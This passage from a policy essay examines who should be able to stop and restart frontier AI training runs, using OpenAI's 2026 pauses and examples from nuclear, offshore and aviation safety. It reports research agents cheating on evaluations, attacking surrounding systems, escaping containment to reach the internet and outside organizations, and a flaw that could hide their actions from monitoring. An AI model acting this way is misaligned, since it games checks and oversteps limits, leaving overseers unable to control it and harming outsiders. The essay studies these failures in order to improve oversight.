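Neither OpenAI nor the journalists who covered the pauses seem to have said who ordered them or who allowed training to resume. Altman publicly defended the summer pause, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities grew faster than its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That gives the company's reason, but not whether he made the decision himself, accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or was persuaded by the board.

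In its August 26 account, OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the existing rules were unclear in July.

### Who may stop work at once

A company's leaders can take a day to decide on a two-week pause, but an emergency stop has to come from whoever is on duty. Under OpenAI's August rules, automated monitoring pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

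The deadline in OpenAI's rule matters because it makes stopping the default when staff can't make sense of an alert. If the staff on duty first had to establish that an alert was real, a run could continue all night while they investigated a confusing one.

Toyota has long used a similar rule in its car factories. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. Workers pull the cord often because most pulls cause little disruption.

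False alarms cost more in AI training, but pausing by default can still be worth it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run uses $2.4 million of computing power a day, so a five-hour pause costs $500,000. If 1 in 200 unresolved alerts is real, and a real one would cause $200 million of damage, the expected damage from ignoring an alert is $1 million. Pausing is therefore cheaper on average, even though 199 out of 200 pauses are unnecessary.

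OpenAI's rule did not work as intended on September 20. The automatic shutdown failed, so the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Contact with the outside internet should presumably trigger a top-priority alert, and if it did, the staff missed their deadline by two hours. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the human delay but make a fault in the shutdown system more serious.

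In other hazardous industries, any worker can often stop the work. At US Department of Energy sites, federal rules give this power to any worker who discovers an imminent danger or another serious hazard. Since 2013, offshore oil companies in US waters have had to let everyone on a facility stop work without fear of reprisal. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig already had this power in April 2010, but the crew misread a pressure test and continued. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. Workers can't be expected to stop work over a danger they haven't recognized, so an AI company that lets any engineer halt a run should also tell its engineers what to look for.

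### When conditions leave the approved plan

A run can also become unsafe without setting off an alarm, because conditions no longer match what the approvers expected. The best-known example comes from the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine.

In April 1986 the plant's engineers wanted to test whether, after a loss of outside electricity, a turbine still spinning down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. The plan called for running the reactor at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, well below its full 3,200.

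The plant's management approved the test and treated it as mainly electrical. The reactor's designers and the Soviet nuclear safety regulator did not approve it. A Soviet commission later concluded that they should have reviewed the test, but that the rules at the time did not require them to. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic energy agency, published the commission's report alongside its own in 1992.

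On April 25, operators began lowering the power. A grid controller in Kyiv asked them to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test from the afternoon until the night, and a new shift took over at midnight. Soon afterward the power fell unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts. The operators could raise it only to about 200, less than a third of the planned minimum, and they started the test anyway at 1:23 a.m.

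The reactor was especially unstable at low power, and the operators had withdrawn most of its control rods to keep it running. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button about half a minute into the test, the rods began moving back in. A flaw in their design made them briefly strengthen the chain reaction in the lower part of the core before they could weaken it. The power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months.

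Soviet officials at first put most of the blame on the operators, and the advisory group's 1986 report largely agreed. Its 1992 report gave much more weight to the reactor's design. It also said that the rules had not forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, contrary to an earlier claim, so the only power limit the operators broke was the figure in the test plan.

Chernobyl is a good example of an approval that should have expired automatically. The managers had approved a test at 700 megawatts or more, but the operators ran it at 200, which nobody had approved. If the plan had required them to stop and seek new approval whenever the power left the approved range, they would have known to stop without having to understand the reactor's physics.

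A training run could have similar limits. The approval might apply only while the model stays below a certain cybersecurity score, has no internet access, and has every use of tools monitored. If any condition stopped being true, the run would pause until somebody approved it again. The developer would have to choose the conditions carefully, because staff soon ignore a limit they cross every few days for harmless reasons.

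An emergency stop can make things worse, as the shutdown button did at Chernobyl. Pausing a training run is usually much safer than shutting down an unstable reactor, but it won't remove programs that the model has already started on other people's computers. Developers should therefore rehearse the whole response, including the cleanup, under realistic conditions.

### What it should take to restart

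OpenAI restarted work three times in 2026, with more evidence each time.

In early July, the security team repaired the weakness it had found, but the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing, and the messages were back within days. Staff at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey made much the same mistake in February 1983. The plant's automatic shutdown system failed, but an operator pressed the manual button at almost the same moment, so the staff didn't notice the failure. They restarted the reactor, and three days later the automatic system failed again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then told plants to have a systematic procedure for finding the cause of every unplanned shutdown before restarting.

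Before the August restart, OpenAI looked for causes and found that the Hugging Face agents had been trying to cheat on an evaluation and rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, 93 percent were among those 198. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had been increasing during an earlier training run, which had rewarded it. The company began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task was broken or impossible, strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring, and used smaller runs to gather evidence about behavior.

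OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. But the September incident involved an internal research model, and Astra's encouraging results are weak evidence of how a different model will behave. That incident came only 23 days after the large run restarted. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient.

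In September, OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That is a weak criterion because an outsider can't check whether a company is confident. OpenAI's actions were better than this criterion. It barred internet access during frontier training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. The teams found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed, Reuters reported.

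Finding new flaws shows that the search was serious, but more may remain. A developer can estimate how many with a method that software testers borrowed from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of these flaws were found by both. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the flaws, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain. The real number is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for both teams to find, but a developer could still refuse to restart the run until the estimate was close to zero.

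Outside checking was also incomplete. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after the restart.

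After a serious failure, the burden of proof should be on the people who want to restart, as it is under the rules for US commercial reactors. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, investigate, and record the cause and the basis for the repair, and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorizes it. For many smaller problems, the operator can make the repair and continue without the commission's authorization. An AI company could make the same distinction, requiring only a note from the engineer on duty after a false alarm but a full investigation if a model reaches somebody else's computers.

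### Whether the person who stopped a run must approve its return

An engineer's power to stop a run has little effect if a manager can restart it five minutes later without explanation. But if the run can't resume without that engineer's consent, every engineer with this power has a permanent veto, and a company would then be reluctant to give the power to many people.

Industries differ on who can stop dangerous work and who can let it restart. On an offshore facility, anyone can stop the work, but one designated person there decides when the danger has passed and must record the decision in writing. In US mines, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out of the area, and they can't return until an inspector agrees that the danger is gone.

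The offshore rule seems closer to what a training run needs, with some changes. The designated person should not be in charge of the run, since that person has the most to gain from a quick restart. Whoever stopped the run should receive the written reasons before training resumes and have a short time to appeal to someone more senior. The approver should also have to contact anyone who has recently reported odd behavior by the same models. In July, that would have led OpenAI's security leaders to the team that had noticed the message board in late May.

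### The cost of losing a lead

The main objection to pausing is that competitors would keep going. President Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He accused people of wanting to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to Condon.

OpenAI's two pauses took up about 20 of the 74 days between July 19 and October 1, more than a quarter of the time, and OpenAI expects to have to pause again. A company that lost a quarter of its training time every year would probably fall behind an equally capable rival that lost none.

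However, a 20-day pause need not cause a 20-day delay, because researchers can continue with smaller runs and other work. OpenAI also spent some of the lost time building sandboxes and monitoring that it would have needed anyway. The second pause was less than half as long as the first, possibly because much of that work was already done or because the investigation was less thorough.

In August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published, according to Axios. Building safeguards before a model needs them is better than stopping to build them afterward, but a developer that plans never to pause is relying on its safeguards to work the first time. OpenAI believed that it had strengthened its safeguards enough in August, and it was wrong.

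The objection may carry weight against a long halt, but it is a poor reason to continue a run after its containment has failed. A rival's progress doesn't make the run safer, and another incident could delay the company longer than the pause would. By late October, OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past activity and had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents.

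## Review and approval from outside the company

Neither American nor European law requires a government's permission to train a frontier model, so OpenAI did not need a license when it restarted its largest training run in August 2026. By comparison, a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to start a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States. The law does impose other duties on AI companies, and they have voluntarily accepted some outside review.

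### What the law requires before a run

A law can require a company to notify an authority, publish information, assess a risk or obtain permission. Of these, only a permission requirement lets a government stop a run before it starts.

| Rule | Notify | Publish | Assess | Obtain permission | Reaches training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, once the company knows a model will pass a computing threshold | A summary of the training data | Severe risks, throughout the model's life | No | Partly |
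| EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office, which receives the company's safety framework and a report on each model before release | Summaries, where needed | Risks during development and before release | No | Yes, but the company judges itself |
| California's SB 53 | The state, about serious incidents and the risks of internal use | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | As the company's own framework describes | No | Very little |
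| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state, about serious incidents | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | No | Very little |
| US voluntary testing | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | The government may test a model before release | Not formally | No |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission may hear about a run before it begins, but it cannot approve or reject the plan. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model.

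The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the Act, goes further on training. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. In the framework it wrote partly to meet the Code, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification, which is close to making its approval conditional on those assumptions.

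However, the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and they may never apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. OpenAI did not plan to release the research models that caused trouble at the company in May and June 2026, so the strictest published rule on training may not have covered them.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require any of these reports or summaries before a training run. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed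 that requirement.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law and signed it in December 2025. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Even the stronger bill covered only the release of models, so it would not have required anyone to approve a training run.

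### The American voluntary system

A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, a small fraction of what one leading training run costs.

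The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton recounts that officials acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation. They later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. In practice, the government could therefore veto a release, but companies could not know in advance what would trigger a veto or what evidence would satisfy officials.

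On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A company can leave a voluntary accord without breaking the law, though it may lose favor with the White House.

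### Reviewers the companies have let in

Anthropic says it will work toward having outsiders review its Risk Reports in public. Its policy requires such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much from its public version that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewer then gets a nearly complete copy within a week of when the board and the Trust receive the report, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

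The terms protect the reviewer's independence in some ways. The reviewer can't be an organization whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. It may publish criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, its redactions or its conduct during the review, as long as it keeps confidential details secret. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before it goes to the board, so the formal review can begin after the decision. Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, and calls the arrangement an experiment.

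About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check covers only procedure, so a report that was on time would pass even if its risk estimate were badly wrong.

In 2025, METR examined Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and agreed that the risk was very low, although it disagreed with some of the reasoning. METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's internal systems is stronger evidence of the value of outside access, because it gave OpenAI specific flaws to repair. Neither review was a condition of starting a training run.

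In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines and its arrangement with METR bring outsiders in during training, early enough for their findings to change a run. But OpenAI does not seem to have given these outsiders the power to stop a run.

Another approach is to place evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun doing this. An embedded evaluator can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a report, such as staff routinely ignoring an alarm. But over time the evaluator may get used to the alarm too. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally limited how many years its inspectors can be stationed at one power plant.

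"Audit" can mean very different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from the lowest, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to the highest, continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A company that advertises an audit should have to say which level it means.

Who pays the auditor also matters. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after it emerged that its accounts were misleading. An AI auditor that also sells safety research to its client could face the same temptation to keep the client happy. One remedy is for companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

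Companies could also use internal auditors, who are employees but report to the board instead of the executives. Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for this in 2023. Internal auditors could check every month whether staff had approved each restart in writing, and might find missing approvals that an outside firm visiting once a year would not. They are less independent than outside reviewers, so they work best alongside them.

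### Promises missed, delayed and disputed

Most of the known lapses concern release or testing, because companies have made few promises about starting a run. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It also said that some tests might have underestimated its models because staff had not used standard techniques for getting the best performance. The company judged that both lapses had posed at most minimal risk. The second was potentially much more serious, because a late test can still give the right answer.

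Other companies have missed larger deadlines. xAI promised a finished safety policy by May 2025 but published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its safety documentation. Google said it was keeping its commitments, partly because the first version was experimental. British members of parliament accused it of breaking an international pledge.

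A company can also avoid violating a rule by changing it. In May 2025, about a week before activating stricter security for a new model, Anthropic dropped the requirement that this security protect against sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been reasonable, but a reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic complied would not have noticed that compliance had become easier. Outside reviewers should therefore compare each policy with the previous version.

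The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

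In August 2026, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. This admission bears most directly on approval, because anyone who approved the unmonitored runs on the assumption that staff were watching them was mistaken. Companies probably report only some of their lapses, and a company that discloses them can look worse than one that keeps them secret.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an independent grader, gave Anthropic an A− for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C− and Google DeepMind a D. In both that edition and the December 2025 one, no company scored above a D for its plans to control the most dangerous future systems. Anthropic's A− mostly reflects its corporate structure and transparency, so it doesn't contradict the company's low score in the study of twelve companies' safety frameworks. Neither assessment tested whether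 anyone could stop a training run.

After the agents' escapes in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reports that the government can investigate and for more visibility into internal deployments. Arnold said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". The summer's events support this. OpenAI's accounts were unusually detailed, but the company chose when to publish them and what to leave out.

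### The case for and against a license

In June 2026, Amodei proposed modeling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed its tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) observed that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was also arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. In a November essay, he also proposed legislation on risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI that builds better AI.

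The best argument for requiring a license is that the people who would suffer most from a disastrous run have no say in whether it starts. The requirement would also apply to every developer, so a careful company would not fall behind its competitors by waiting. And companies would know the requirements in advance, which they didn't with Fable 5.

Sexton compares two ways to organize mandatory review. CAISI could conduct the reviews with a budget of at least $100 million a year. It could use classified information, but it might be slow, and a president could use it against a company he disliked. The government could instead license private auditors. They might work faster and be harder for the White House to control, but AI companies would pay them, so they could end up approving runs without real scrutiny.

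The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would create such auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The bill is one of the few proposals that would let a government stop training. But it would not require anyone to approve a run beforehand, and Sexton objects that it also would not require anyone to decide whether a model is safe to release.

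Opponents think licensing would slow progress and protect the companies that are already ahead. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are notorious for long queues. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that restrictions on openly published models would hurt smaller firms. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic.

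Amodei responds in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that many rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Such exemptions largely address the concern about cost. If a review cost $10 million, it would add 2 percent to a $500 million run, and a start-up training small models would pay nothing. The exemptions don't address the concern about openly published models, because a developer who gives a powerful model away may have little revenue to pay for tests.

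A more serious difficulty is that the licensor might not know enough. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that regulators had not fully understood pushed their noses down. AI regulators would probably depend on the companies even more, because the technology changes faster and most of the experts work for the companies.

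One compromise would be to review frontier training runs the way the United States reviews drug trials. Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends its plan and safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration. It may start 30 days later unless the agency objects, and the agency can halt the trial at any time. An AI developer could similarly file its safety case 30 days before a frontier run and again before giving the model new tools. This would delay most runs very little if the developer filed while still preparing the hardware. But because a run could go ahead if the agency didn't respond, an understaffed agency would let dangerous runs through. Unless Congress funded the reviewers properly, the rule would in practice only require developers to notify the agency.

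### Limits that rivals would share

OpenAI's proposal of November 30, 2026, would require every developer to show adequate safeguards at each agreed threshold. It also calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026) quotes this phrase in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which presents the limits as a way to preserve human freedom and agency while continuing to build smarter AI.

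OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to measure how far models have advanced. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next word a one in four chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Measuring perplexity takes little computation, and the result is hard to exaggerate if the test text is secret.

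Perplexity alone is a poor trigger for outside review of the runs that have caused the most trouble. It measures how well a model predicts text, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Two models with a perplexity of 3 could therefore pose very different risks. Companies also divide text into pieces in different ways, so they would have to agree on a common unit before comparing scores. A shared threshold would also need direct tests of dangerous abilities, and probably a rule that any large reinforcement learning run counts as crossing it.

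Downes, a Canadian education researcher, thinks the proposal amounts to "no limits". That would be a fair description if each company judged its own safeguards and the limits rose whenever the companies were ready, but it is too harsh if companies must convince someone independent before they pass a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that it would help if an agreement named who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

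OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* made an earlier, more modest proposal in September for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. Companies could start sharing incident reports before agreeing on any threshold. If OpenAI had described the unauthorized message board to its rivals in June, they could have searched their own systems for one, regardless of their views on limiting superintelligence.

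### Whether antitrust law allows it

Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If five AI companies agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat that as an agreement among sellers to withhold a better product.

Good intentions are not a complete defense to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the court replied that the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. An AI company that defended a joint pause by saying the race was too dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

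The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. Courts are generally more tolerant of technical safety standards, particularly when an open process sets them and any company can meet them. An example is a requirement to test the shutdown system before every run, which lets a company start whenever it likes once it has done the test. Agreeing on when runs will start, or telling rivals when the next one will begin, is much riskier. OpenAI's thresholds could resemble either a safety standard or an agreement on timing, depending on whether a company that meets them is free to proceed.

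Under antitrust law, companies may safely lobby together for a law that binds them all, and each may decide on its own to pause or delay a training run. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, although a favorable reply would not stop a customer from suing. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to have the government set any shared limit.

### Four tests an outsider can apply

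Until someone outside the companies has the power to approve training runs, the public has to judge each company's own process. People who can't evaluate the technical evidence can still check four things.

| Test | OpenAI in 2026 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a record dated before the run started? | It had a written case for the model that escaped in September, but published only a summary afterward | Its regular Risk Reports don't have to come before a run |
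| Does the company name who decided? | Not for its pauses or restarts | Its policy names two executives, but doesn't require them to decide before each run |
| Did a dissenter get an answer? | Its guidelines require a reply to a dissent report, but it has not published one | Internal criticism goes to the deciders, who don't have to reply |
| Has a review ever led to a refusal or delay? | It has delayed runs, including its largest | It has delayed a run, apparently on its own initiative |

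The date of a safety case matters because people who know how a run ended will remember their reasons differently. A company can prove the date without revealing secrets by publishing a cryptographic hash of the safety case, a short string of characters calculated from the document. Changing even one comma produces a different string, so an auditor who is later shown the document can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has rewritten it. The hash proves that the document existed when the hash was published, but not that the document was any good.

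The company should name the person who made the decision, rather than attribute it to "leadership" or "we". If it is worried about harassment, it could give the name to a regulator and publish only the job title. An outsider checking how the company handled dissent should look for a specific objection and a reply that addresses it. "We considered a range of views" would not be enough, but a redacted exchange would be if a reader could still tell which claim the objector doubted and why the decider accepted it.

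The last test identifies a review process that approves every run. If a company's runs are risky enough that a good reviewer would delay 1 in 10, that reviewer would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of approving 40 in a row. An outsider who sees such a record should ask whether the company's runs were unusually safe or its reviewers were unwilling to object.

Companies postpone training runs for safety, but also for other reasons, such as late chips. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had put its largest planned run on hold. That delay was for safety, but it followed an incident. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei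 said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution, because the company acted before anything went wrong, but weaker evidence that a reviewer can stop a run, since the chief executive announced the delay himself and may have wanted it all along. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research to improve future models. That wait would be a natural time for a review if the company said who would look for problems and what findings would extend it.
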